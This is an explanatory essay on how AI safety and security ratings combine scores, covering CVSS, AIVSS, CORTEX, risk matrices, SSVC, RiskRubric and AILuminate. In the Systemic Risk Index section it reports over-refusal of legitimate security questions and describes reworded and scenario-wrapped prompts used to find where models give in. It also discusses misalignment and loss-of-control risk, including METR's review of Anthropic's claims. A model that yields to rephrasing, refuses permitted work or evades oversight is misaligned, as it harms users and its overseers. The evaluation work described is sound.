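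The best-known switch to a geometric mean came in 2010, when the United Nations Development Programme changed the formula of its Human Development Index. The index combines health, education and income, and under the old average a high income could fully make up for poor health. The new formula limited this but created unexpected trade-offs. In a geometric mean, the effect of a gain in one area depends on the scores in the others, so an extra year of life adds very little to the score of a country with an income index close to zero. In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010), the economist Martin Ravallion calculated that the implied value of an extra year of life under the new formula was about 50 cents per person in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries.

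This objection is weaker for AI systems. A buyer may well think that better reliability is worth little in an agent that leaks all the data it holds. But the buyer would still have to work out the trade-offs to judge whether they are acceptable, and a geometric mean makes them harder to see than a list of percentages does.

Using the minimum score as the composite prevents high scores from offsetting a low one, but it also discards most of the information. A model that scores 79 on privacy and 99 on everything else would rank below Model N. The minimum also exaggerates measurement error. If a model's true score is 80 on all six pillars and each measurement is typically off by about four points in either direction, its lowest measured score will be about 75 on average. Adding more pillars would lower that average further, even if the model didn't change.

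Floors keep the average but stop it from rescuing a system that fails in a critical area. In Lonkar's version, a system passes only if its total is high enough and its error rate in each critical area is low enough. The error rate that counts is the upper end of a confidence interval, meaning the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the test results. This matters because a short test can easily miss a rare failure. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is

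1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

An agent that resisted all 200 of a tester's attack prompts could still have a failure rate of 1.5 percent, or about one in 70. To show with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs 2,995 trials without an error. For the same confidence in six critical areas at once, the standard cautious correction raises the requirement to about 4,800 trials for each area. Lonkar adds that trials are often not independent, which raises the number of trials needed.

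Floors have drawbacks besides expense. Someone has to choose them, and as with weights, no measurement can show that 60 is right and 55 is wrong. A floor of 60 also excludes a system that scores 59 and admits one that scores 60, though the test may not be precise enough to distinguish them. Floors still suit purchasing better than the alternatives, because a buyer can explain a privacy floor in one sentence, set it for the job in question and apply it to any rating that publishes its pillar scores. The buyer can then use the weighted average to rank the remaining systems, as Lonkar suggests.

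### Worst-case scoring in the Systemic Risk Index

The methods described so far deal with weakness in a whole area. A model can also be weak less visibly, by refusing a dangerous request in one wording and granting it in another. The Systemic Risk Index (Emmerson and colleagues, September 2026) shows how much this affects a score. It tests 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, with the items grouped under four risks from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

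Each model first answers the items as published. These answers don't count towards the score, because developers may have trained on the benchmarks. Hermes 4 70B, an open model, then paraphrases each request and changes its register, for instance from technical to casual. The pipeline also puts the request in a different form, such as "list the steps", and asks the model being tested to reconsider its first answer. Finally, Hermes builds a workplace scenario around the request, with instructions for an AI assistant and background documents.

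The average score includes all the reworded versions and scenarios. The worst-case score is the average of each item's lowest result. The table shows scores for seven of the 18 models, rounded to one decimal place.

| Model | Original wording | Rewordings | Scenarios | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 93.2 | 89.9 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
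| GPT 5.6 Sol | 79.9 | 79.3 | 88.1 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74.4 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.4 | 78.5 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 81.2 | 80.3 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 49.3 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 16.2 |

Across all 18 models, a model's worst-case score is between 14.8 and 36.6 points below its average. Claude Sonnet 5 has the smallest drop and Llama 3.1 8B has the largest. Llama's average is level with Gemma 4 31B's, but its worst-case score is more than 14 points lower. A buyer who expects users to rephrase a request until it works should therefore prefer Gemma, but comparing the averages would not show this.

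Scores on the original wordings are also a poor guide to performance in the scenarios. Qwen 3.7 Flash scores higher than GPT 5.6 Sol on the original wordings but almost 24 points lower in the scenarios.

Switching to worst-case scoring changes the scores much more than the ranking. The top three models and the bottom five keep their places, and none of the others moves more than two places. But with a fixed pass mark of 70 points, 13 models would pass on the average score and only the two Claude models would pass on the worst-case score.

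Some of the drop comes from arithmetic. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of handling any version of any request correctly, with errors occurring at random, and a rater tests five versions of each request. Its average score would be 90, but it would get all five versions right for only 59 percent of requests (0.9⁵), so its worst-case score would be 59. This model has no particular weakness for the average to hide. The lower score is still meaningful because a persistent attacker could exploit the random errors, but it depends on how many versions the rater tries. With six versions, it would fall to 53.

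Flawed rewordings can lower the score too. A human rater compared 96 rewritten items with the originals and judged that 83 percent still tested the same harm. The figure was 67 percent for manipulation items, and only 50 percent for the paraphrases and changes of register in that category. Worst-case scoring is especially vulnerable to these flaws because one faulty version can decide an item's result.

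The grading was fairly reliable. Where a benchmark has no fixed answer key, two AI models grade the responses. Emmerson and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Two human raters agreed with each other at 0.82, and the AI graders agreed with the humans at 0.78 and 0.79. Manipulation was again the weakest category for the AI graders, at 0.66 and 0.71.

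The worst-case score is still an average over items, benchmarks and risks, so it can hide a weak area. Google's 97.2 and 24.6 are both worst-case figures. The score also weights benchmarks unequally, which the list of benchmarks doesn't show. The published totals match a plain average of the four risks, and each risk is a plain average of its benchmarks. Loss of control has only one benchmark, a set of forced-choice questions about power, resources and survival, so that test makes up a quarter of the total. Manipulation has 11 graded tests, and each makes up about 2 percent.

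Emmerson and colleagues deliberately leave some results out of the total. One is a benchmark that tests whether models refuse legitimate security questions. Anthropic's models score lowest on it, at 54.6, and Mistral's score highest, at 98.8. Elsewhere in the index, Anthropic ranks highest and Mistral lowest. The exclusion makes sense in an index of risk, since a model that refused to write any code would look perfectly safe on cyber offence. But a security team that needs its questions answered would still want to see the benchmark score.

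### Whether users understand the settings

The dashboard lets visitors switch between average and worst-case scores and open each risk to see the benchmarks behind it. The 21 people in the user study rated 13 statements about the dashboard from 1 to 5. The table shows how many of them gave each statement a 4 or 5.

| Statement, in short | Agreed, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| I understand what the score represents | 20 |
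| It is clear whether higher is better | 20 |
| I can tell whether I'm seeing the average or the worst case | 17 |
| I can tell evidence about a model from evidence about a company | 16 |
| I understand how capability weights affect the ranking | 16 |
| The dashboard encourages me to try other settings | 15 |
| I can easily find the sources, methods and limitations | 15 |
| I understand how the choice of average or worst case can change the interpretation of a company's ranking | 14 |
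| I understand how the capability weights are determined | 14 |
| I can read the grades without relying on color | 13 |
| I can tell missing results from poor ones | 12 |
| It is clear that one total can't show that a company is safe | 12 |
| I understand what the score does not represent | 10 |

Most participants could find the controls, and somewhat fewer felt they understood how the controls affected a ranking. The second-to-last statement is the most relevant to masking. Nine of the 21 participants didn't agree that the dashboard made this limit clear, even though it was designed to discourage overconfidence in a single number. The study didn't test whether anyone would make a better purchase.

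### When a low risk score reflects low ability

The capability weights in the survey belong to a slider on the dashboard. It combines a model's safety score *s* with its capability *c*, taken from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, in a weighted geometric mean:

score(*w*) = *s*¹⁻ʷ × (100 − *c*)ʷ

The score depends only on the model's behavior at *w* = 0 and only on its lack of ability at *w* = 1, where the least capable model gets the best score. Lack of ability improves the score on the reasoning that a capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves.

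Suppose a strong model has a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60, and a weak one has a safety score of 60 and a capability of 20. Let *w* be the weight given to inability, which is 100 minus capability. At *w* = 0, the strong model leads by 80 to 60. At *w* = 0.5, the scores are √(80 × 40) = 57 and √(60 × 80) = 69, so the weak model leads. The two models tie at about *w* = 0.29. Test results can't determine the right *w*, because it depends on which risks worry the buyer. Inability is reassuring in a model that might help someone build a weapon, but in an agent that handles refunds it may cause the mistakes the buyer wants to avoid.

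Other ratings may mix the two without offering a slider. AQtive Guard's *Model & MCP Risk Rankings* combine results on jailbreaks, misuse, toxicity, security and robustness into a weighted security score. Microsoft's DialoGPT-small, a small, old chatbot model, gets 79, and OpenAI's far more capable GPT-4o gets 78. DialoGPT-small may score this well because it can't produce much that is useful to an attacker, whatever it is asked. If so, the two models have almost the same score for quite different reasons.

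The same distinction applies to judgements about the most capable models. In October 2026 METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published its "Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report". Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

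Anthropic's conclusion and METR's would both be rated "low" on a rating scale, but the ratings may not stay valid for the same length of time. If the risk is low because the safeguards are good, it can stay low with a more capable model as long as the safeguards keep working. If it is low because the model's abilities are limited, the next upgrade may raise it, so a buyer or insurer who relies on that rating needs a new assessment whenever the vendor changes the model.

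## Severity formulas built on ranked categories

The pillar scores in a weighted average often start as percentages, such as the share of attack prompts an agent resists, but severity scores for security flaws usually start as words. For example, an assessor decides whether an agent has no, partial or full autonomy. A formula then converts the answer to 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds it to other answers or multiplies it by them.

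The words form an ordinal scale, so any numbers that rise in the right order fit them equally well. But the choice of numbers can change which of two risks is rated worse. The table shows two hypothetical flaws in a refund agent.

| | Autonomy | Tool access | Memory | Sum if partial = 0.5 | Sum if partial = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw P | Full | None | None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Flaw Q | Partial | Partial | Partial | 1.5 | 0.75 |

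Flaw Q is worse under one coding and flaw P is worse under the other. Neither coding is wrong, because nobody has measured whether partial autonomy is half or a quarter as dangerous as full autonomy. Multiplication has the same problem. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, two mediums score 4, while a low and a high score 3. If high counts as 5, the two mediums still score 4, but the low and the high score 5.

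If flaw P is at least as bad as flaw Q on every factor and worse on at least one, P has the higher sum under any numbers that keep the categories in order. The ranking can depend on the numbers chosen when each flaw is worse than the other on some factor, and those are the cases in which people most want a formula to decide.

### CVSS, the standard score for software flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 count as Medium, from 7.0 as High and from 9.0 as Critical. Under version 3.1, the assessor makes eight judgments. Four cover how close the attacker has to get, how difficult the attack conditions are, what access rights the attacker needs, and whether a user has to do something, such as click a link. Another, called scope, covers whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component. The last three cover the damage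 to confidentiality, data integrity and system availability.

Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let attackers read the memory of web servers, shows how CVSS calculates a score. An attacker could exploit it over a network (0.85), under easy conditions (0.77), with no access rights (0.85) and no help from a user (0.85). CVSS multiplies these four numbers and a constant, 8.22, to get 3.89. The damage to confidentiality was high (0.56), and multiplying that by another constant, 6.42, gives 3.60. The sum, rounded up to the next tenth, is 7.5, or High. If an assessor thought that a user had to take part, the last 0.85 would become 0.62 and the score would fall to 6.5, or Medium.

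The constants in the CVSS formula have no physical meaning. Art Manion, a vulnerability analyst at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute who worked on CVSS, explained in *Desperately Seeking Severity* (2017) that experts rank flaws by severity and "then create math to fit". Heartbleed had scored only 5.0 under CVSS version 2, which used different categories and equations.

*Towards Improving CVSS*, published by the institute in 2018, objected that nobody had justified the formula, either in theory or with data, and that companies were treating a measure of technical severity as a measure of risk. Manion, a co-author, gave examples in TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*. He compared some of the arithmetic to adding "fastest" to "fastest". He also pointed out that the operator of a safety-critical machine may care far more about keeping it running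 than about keeping its data secret, but the equation uses the same weights for everyone.

Confusing severity with risk makes a large difference in practice. CVSS lets users adjust the basic score for their own circumstances, but many never do. Of the flaws that Manion's team scored under version 2, 47 percent were High on the basic score, but only 8 percent were High after the team accounted for available patches, known attacks and the affected organizations' circumstances.

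Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) partly answered the complaint about the formula in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, which tested whether the equation matches what experts believe. Spring had also co-written the 2018 critique. Twelve of the people who maintain CVSS compared 66 types of flaw, which account for 90 percent of the entries in the main US vulnerability database. The researchers merged the 12 sets of comparisons by a voting procedure, then found the scores closest to CVSS's own that fit the merged ranking perfectly. The CVSS scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most.

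So the odd constants do little harm to the ranking if the experts are right. The study couldn't test whether they are, because it compared CVSS scores with the opinions of CVSS's maintainers, not with the damage that flaws cause. It also covered version 3, and version 4.0 has since replaced the equation with a table of scores for groups of flaws that experts had ranked.

### When assessors choose different words

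Even a well-fitted equation produces inconsistent scores if its users rate the same flaw differently. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues had 196 CVSS users rate common types of flaw. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." For every flaw the researchers examined, about 60 percent gave one answer on scope and 40 percent gave the other.

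Nine months later, 59 of the participants each rated two of the same flaws again, and 68 percent of them put at least one in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43 percent) changed, with 24 going down and 27 going up. This looks more like noise than a general shift in opinion.

The figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary flaws. The researchers chose two of the four repeated cases because participants had disagreed about them the first time. The other two were missing precautions, which arguably don't belong in CVSS because an attacker can't exploit them directly. For one of those, a participant admitted to picking "physical access" arbitrarily because it produced a low score, although assessors are supposed to choose the categories first and calculate the score from them.

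### AIVSS and its ten agent factors

OWASP's AIVSS starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do. In version 0.8, from March 2026, the assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. The table's last column shows OWASP's values for one of its examples, in which an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal.

| Factor | What earns a full 1 | Example |
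|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without human approval | 0.5 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 0 |
| Language | Takes actions directly from natural-language prompts | 1 |
| Context | Bases decisions on many signals from its surroundings | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Behaves variably, with weak guardrails | 1 |
| Opacity | Leaves no way to trace why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | Keeps long-term memory across sessions | 1 |
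| Identity | Can switch roles or cross customer boundaries | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works in a complex network of agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 1 |
| **Sum** | | **6.5** |

The agentic AI risk score, or AARS, fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

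The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

The flaw in the example has a CVSS score of 2.1. With a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no safeguards, AARS is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. The total is 7.08, which rounds to 7.1 and moves the flaw's rating from Low to High.

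That result depends on one factor rated "partial". If partial counted as 0.25, the factor sum would be 6.25 and the score 6.9, or Medium. The full mark for self-modification is also debatable. OWASP gives it because the agent updates its own goal, but OWASP's rubric gives a 1 only to agents that can change their tools or control flow, or run code they have written. An assessor who gave self-modification 0.5 would get an overall score of 6.7.

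Recoding can also reverse the order of OWASP's examples. Its cascading failures example scores 9.4 and its identity impersonation example scores 9.3. If partial factors are coded as 0.25, the scores become 9.1 and 9.2. The cascading failures score falls further because that example has four partial factors, while the impersonation example has only one.

OWASP warns about some of this. It writes that "AIVSS scores are not interval data," meaning that a step from 5 to 6 needn't equal a step from 9 to 10. It tells users not to average scores and to treat scores in the same severity band as equivalent. If users follow this advice, the reversal between 9.4 and 9.3 is harmless. But the warning applies only to the finished scores, which the formula has already produced by adding ordinal values. The advice also doesn't help with the goal-manipulation example, where the recoding moves the flaw into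 another band.

The advice to rely on bands also has a drawback, because AIVSS pushes scores toward the top of the scale. Without safeguards, the final score is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10, with the agent factors setting the weight on the 10. If an agent scores 1 on every factor and a working attack exists, even a flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 gets 9.7. OWASP's ten examples range from 2.1 to 9.4 on CVSS and cover all four severity bands, but on AIVSS seven are Critical and three are High. A security team that followed the advice would give seven flaws the same top priority. The spread may be wider in practice, since OWASP chose these examples to illustrate serious risks and assumed no safeguards in any of them.

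Strong safeguards cap the score at 6.7, so no flaw they cover can rate higher than Medium. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier behind this cap provisional. The designers chose it by consensus and plan to adjust it as users report how well safeguards work.

Earlier versions of the formula gave very different results. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payments protocol for agents, used version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score with the agent factors. In one case a CVSS score of 8.9 became 6.3, so accounting for the agent's abilities made the flaw look less severe. That result implies that the agent factors added up to about 4, and with the same inputs version 0.8 would give 9.3. A buyer comparing AIVSS scores from two vendors needs to check that both used the same version.

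### CORTEX and counts of reported incidents

AIVSS leaves out how often a kind of failure happens. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, try to include it. They sort AI failures into 29 groups, such as prompt injection (hiding instructions in the text a model reads) and leaks of personal data. Each group gets a likelihood *L* from 0 to 5, based on how its number of reports in the public AI Incident Database ranks against the other groups, and an impact *I* from 1 to 5. A curve converts their product to a number between 0 and 1:

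*U* = 1 − e^(−*kLI*)

The published scores imply *k* = 0.12. The final score combines *U* with five ratings of the system and its setting, each between 0 and 1:

Score = 0.35*U* + 0.15*C* + 0.15*G* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*E* + 0.15*R*

*C* stands for the social sensitivity of the use, *G* for the level of oversight, *T* for technical exposure, *E* for the reach of the deployment and *R* for the risk left after safeguards. For a general-purpose chatbot, these five together contribute 0.4375 to every group's score. The table shows six of the 29 groups.

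| Group | Reports | *L* | *I* | *L* × *I* | *U* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcomes | 57 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.950 | 0.770 |
| Prompt injection | 42 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.909 | 0.756 |
| Hallucination | 33 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Supply-chain attacks | 15 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 0.699 | 0.682 |
| Feedback-loop abuse | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.438 |
| Overtrust caused by the interface | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.438 |

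Hallucination ranks above supply-chain attacks only because of how the categories are coded. If the category now coded 2 were coded 2.5, which is still between 1 and 3, the product for supply-chain attacks would be 12.5, higher than the product for hallucination.

Likelihoods of zero are a worse problem. Feedback-loop abuse has more reports than interface overtrust and twice the impact rating, yet the two get the same score because their likelihoods are multiplied in as zero. So CORTEX can fail even in the easy case where one risk is at least as bad as the other in every respect. Muhammad and colleagues also run 10,000 simulations to allow for uncertainty, varying the likelihood by up to 10 percent in either direction, but this can't correct the problem because a likelihood of zero stays at zero.

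Incident records leave out undisclosed failures, so a small number of reports doesn't show that a failure is rare. A company can more easily keep quiet about a copied model than about a biased hiring tool, which affects many applicants. The counts also lack a denominator. Forty reports could come from a thousand systems or ten million, and a buyer needs to know which before treating the count as a likelihood. CORTEX also ranks the groups against one another, so every likelihood would stay the same if all types of incident became twice as common.

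The counts are uncertain. Muhammad and colleagues say they assigned each of more than 1,200 incidents to one of the groups, but the numbers in their table add up to 624.

Two other features work against the stated aims. The curve flattens toward the top, although the paper says it makes the most severe combinations escalate disproportionately. Raising *L* × *I* from 0 to 5 adds 0.451 to *U*, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds 0.041. The oversight rating also adds to the risk score, and the suggested values are higher for organizations with externally audited AI management than for those that have only documented their processes. Passing an audit could therefore raise a company's risk score, unless its rating for remaining risk fell enough to compensate.

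### Cox's result on risk matrices

Many companies skip the formula and use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis, impact on the other, and a label in each cell. The best-known critique, Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), shows that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher label, and that in some circumstances it does worse than choosing at random.

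For example, suppose the retailer uses a two-by-two grid. It calls a yearly likelihood high if it is above 50 percent and a loss high if it is above $500,000, with $1 million as the largest possible loss. It rates a risk High if both likelihood and loss are high, Medium if only one is, and Low if neither is.

| Risk | Yearly likelihood | Loss | Label | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
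| Wrong refunds | 65% | $100,000 | Medium | $65,000 |
| Data leak | 40% | $350,000 | Low | $140,000 |

The retailer would deal with the incorrect refunds first, although the data leak has more than twice the expected loss. For both risks, the likelihood and the loss as a share of $1 million add up to 0.75. If that were true of all the retailer's risks, every risk labelled Low would have a higher expected loss than every risk labelled Medium.

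Risk matrices work poorly when frequent risks tend to be small and rare ones large. This plausibly describes AI agents, which may make many mistakes that cause small losses and a few that cause very large ones. A matrix does better when likelihood and impact tend to rise together, but even then its resolution is poor. Cox found that a typical matrix may be able to correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

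### Whether a rough ranking is enough

Defenders of these scores reply that nobody needs exact distances to decide what to fix first. In *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, a post in a mailing-list discussion of the 2018 critique, Smelkovs (2019) argued that CVSS had let the industry separate flaws that need an emergency fix from those that can wait for the next update. Bruce (2019), of Intel's product security team, replied in the same discussion that companies misusing the score had a management problem, not a CVSS problem. Most of the users Wunder and colleagues surveyed would probably agree, since they knew that scores differed between assessors but still found CVSS useful. One found it useful as "rough guidance".

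This is a good defence of the arithmetic. A team with 500 open flaws has to decide which to fix first, and a score that tracks expert opinion to within half a point will usually separate serious flaws from trivial ones. The defence is weaker for the inputs, because triage relies on severity bands, and the bands changed in 43 percent of the repeat ratings. It also doesn't extend to insurers, who need a loss in dollars and can't get one from a ranking.

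### SSVC, a decision tree without arithmetic

After the 2018 critique, the Software Engineering Institute developed an alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021) write in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* that "decisions are not numbers." SSVC keeps the ranked categories but never adds or multiplies them. Instead, a team answers a short series of questions that lead to an action.

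The tree for organizations that use software has four questions:

- Are attackers exploiting the flaw? (no, a demonstration exists, yes)
- How exposed is the system? (small, controlled, open)
- How useful is the flaw to an attacker? (laborious, efficient, super effective)
- How badly would an attack hurt people or the organization's work? (low, medium, high, very high)

The answers lead to one of four actions: defer the fix, schedule it, fix it outside the normal cycle, or fix it immediately. The suggested tree leads to scheduling the fix when a demonstration exists, exposure is controlled, an attack would be laborious and the impact would be high. If attackers start using the flaw, the action changes to fixing it outside the normal cycle.

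Recoding can't change these outcomes, because the categories aren't assigned numbers. Someone has to choose an action for each of the 108 combinations, so the judgments that a formula would hide in its constants are visible, and a colleague who disagrees with one can point to the row. Different organizations can also choose different actions, which addresses Manion's example of the safety-critical machine. A retailer could write similar rules for its refund agent, such as requiring staff approval for every payment if red-teamers have succeeded in extracting a refund.

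SSVC can't rank two flaws that lead to the same action, and applying it takes work. For *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), which compared scoring systems on 600 Microsoft flaws, a security team had to assess each flaw to apply SSVC.

SSVC still depends on people choosing the same answers for the same flaw. Spring and colleagues tested this with six analysts and nine flaws. The analysts agreed more often than chance on every question, but least on those about safety and the organization's mission, which had five possible answers in that version. Five of the six had helped write SSVC, so outsiders might agree less. OWASP is nevertheless drafting an SSVC tree for AI agents and intends people to use it with the AIVSS severity bands.

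## Grades, cut-offs and purchasing decisions

The answers to SSVC's questions directly determine an action, but a buyer with a composite score also needs a rule for turning that score into a decision. The simplest rule is a minimum score.

*Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai*, a September 2025 post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, proposes setting a minimum score, for example 75 out of 100, to keep the weakest models out of production. In RiskRubric's launch results, which the post also reports, totals ranged from 47 to 94 with a median of 81, so more than half of the models would have met that minimum. 54 percent earned an A or a B.

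The post doesn't explain why the cut-off is 75 rather than 70 or 80. Judging by the median and the share of A and B grades, B probably started at around 80, so the rule is a little more lenient than "at least a B". Others recommend different cut-offs. In an article by the software-security company ReversingLabs, Gal Moyal of Noma Security, which helped build RiskRubric, recommends A-rated models for sensitive uses and C-rated models with extra controls for lower-risk ones. John Carberry of Xcape, another security company, suggests a B for a low-risk internal chatbot. Neither cites any losses that his rule would have prevented.

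A letter grade also discards information that the total score contained. Models that score 80 and 89 get the same grade, while models that score 89 and 90 get different ones.

### Margins of error near a cut-off

If an agent resists 180 of 200 attack prompts, its pass rate is 90 percent. The 95 percent margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200) = 0.042

or about 4 points. Over a very large number of similar prompts, the agent's pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86 to 94 percent. With 1,000 prompts the margin would fall to about 2 points, and getting it down to 1 point would take nearly 3,500 prompts.

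A total usually has a smaller margin of error than a single indicator, because errors in different pillars partly cancel out. But any cut-off will misclassify some of the models close to it. If totals are typically off by two points in either direction, a model with a true total of 77 will score below 75 about 16 percent of the time, and one with a true total of 73 will score above 75 just as often. A buyer who screens ten products that each have a true total of 77 should expect to reject one or two of them.

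These margins account only for chance variation in which prompts the tester used. They assume that the prompts are a random sample of the attacks the agent will face and that the grader marks every answer correctly.

### AILuminate's relative grades

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, grades chat models with one called AILuminate. It sends each model prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to privacy, and counts the responses that violate its standard. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Peter Mattson of MLCommons says a nonexpert can "actually understand and reason with" the grades.

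Most of the grades depend on how a model compares with a reference system, and only the top grade has a fixed limit. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) gives the current formula, which divides the model's rate of violating responses by the reference's rate. The table shows the limits for two references. The first violates the standard about 15.4 percent of the time, the rate implied by the limits in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. The second is hypothetical.

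| Grade | Rule | Reference at 15.4% | Reference at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% violating | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference's rate | 0.1–7.7% | 0.1–2% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's rate | 7.7–23.1% | 2–6% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference's rate | 23.1–46.3% | 6–12% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference's rate | Over 46.3% | Over 12% |

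A model with a 7 percent violation rate gets a grade of Very Good against the first reference and Fair against the second. A model can therefore drop two grades without getting worse if small open models become safer and MLCommons updates the reference.

The choice of reference system has already changed. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which reports results for version 1.0, combines the two best "accessible" systems for its reference, meaning open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The October 2026 jailbreak benchmark uses only the second-best accessible system and counts models of up to 31 billion parameters as accessible. The safety benchmark that Maple and colleagues use for comparison is now at version 1.4. A buyer therefore can't assume that a "Good" from 2025 means the same thing as a "Good" from 2026.

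A relative grade suits a buyer who has to choose a system now. MLCommons describes "Good" as competitive with the current state of the art, which helps a retailer decide whether to keep looking. The grade is much less useful to an insurer, who needs to know how often the system will fail.

The bands are also wide. With the first reference, a model could go from 8 percent violating responses to 23 percent and still be graded Good. In the earlier jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5, MLCommons tested 39 systems with and without attacks. Under attack, 35 got a lower grade, including five that fell from Good to Poor. The other four kept their grades, but because the bands are wide, they may still have given many more violating responses.

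Dividing a model's violation rate by a reference's rate doesn't remove errors in the automated grading. Suppose the reference truly violates the standard 2 percent of the time and a model does so 8 percent of the time. The model's rate is four times the reference's, so it should get a Poor. If the grader wrongly flags 5 percent of safe responses, the measured rates become 6.9 and 12.6 percent, the ratio falls to 1.8, and the model gets a Fair. MLCommons lists evaluator error rates "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions" among the limitations of version 0.5.

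MLCommons cautions that its chat benchmark has only negative predictive power, meaning that a bad result reveals a problem but a good one doesn't show that a model is safe. The benchmark also covers only exchanges of one prompt and one response. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, a separate group is working on a standard for agents. For now, an AILuminate grade can help the retailer choose a language model, but the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent built on that model would pay a false refund claim.

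Some models have no grade. MLCommons lists three that qualified for version 1.0 but whose makers prohibited testing or asked it to leave out the results. One is a version of xAI's Grok 3. A tender that requires a "Good" should also specify how to treat products without a grade.

### Scores relative to peers

Cowbell scores companies relative to their peers. In Cowbell's *Ending the Black Box*, co-founder Rajeev Gupta explains that a manufacturer's score of 67 shows how it compares with tens of thousands of other companies, not that it nearly failed a test. If Cowbell reclassified the same business as agricultural, its score might rise above 70. The company could then pass a cut-off of 70 without changing its security.

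Gupta gives two reasons for the difference. The first is that industries face different threats. If the company scores higher as a farm because it would be in less danger, a buyer can reasonably compare scores across industries. The second is that the score measures a company against its peers. In that case, a 70 in a careless industry might represent weaker protection than a 67 in a careful one, and a retailer comparing suppliers from both would be misled. Before setting one minimum score for all its suppliers, the retailer should ask which reason mainly explains the difference.

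### Scores that go out of date

Carberry warns that a model's score is "only valid for a moment in time" because developers keep updating their models. According to Moyal, RiskRubric addresses this by rescanning a model when a new version comes out and re-evaluating every listed model monthly.

Frequent rescans can't detect changes on the buyer's side, such as the retailer's decision to let Agent X pay refunds by itself. A contract can cover these changes by naming the model version, tools and permissions assessed and requiring a new assessment when any of them changes.

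A minimum score requirement should also name the version of the rating. Model M, the hypothetical model whose total fell from 85.0 to 78.8 under RiskRubric's new weights, would meet a requirement of 80 under the old version and fail it under the new one. MLCommons sensibly requires anyone who quotes one of its grades to give the language, the benchmark and its version, the system tested and the date they looked up the result.

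### What RiskRubric's confidence index counts

The confidence index in RiskRubric's second version counts the testing engines, or scanners, behind a score. The first scanners come from Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk. One scanner can catch a failure that another missed, so the count is of some use to buyers.

The number of scanners behind a score doesn't show how closely they agree. Suppose three scanners give one model 78, 79 and 80, and give another 62, 80 and 95. Both models average 79, but the first clears a cut-off of 75 on every scanner, while the second falls well below it on one. A buyer would want to know why that scanner's score was so low, but an index that reports only the average and the number of scanners would treat the two models alike.

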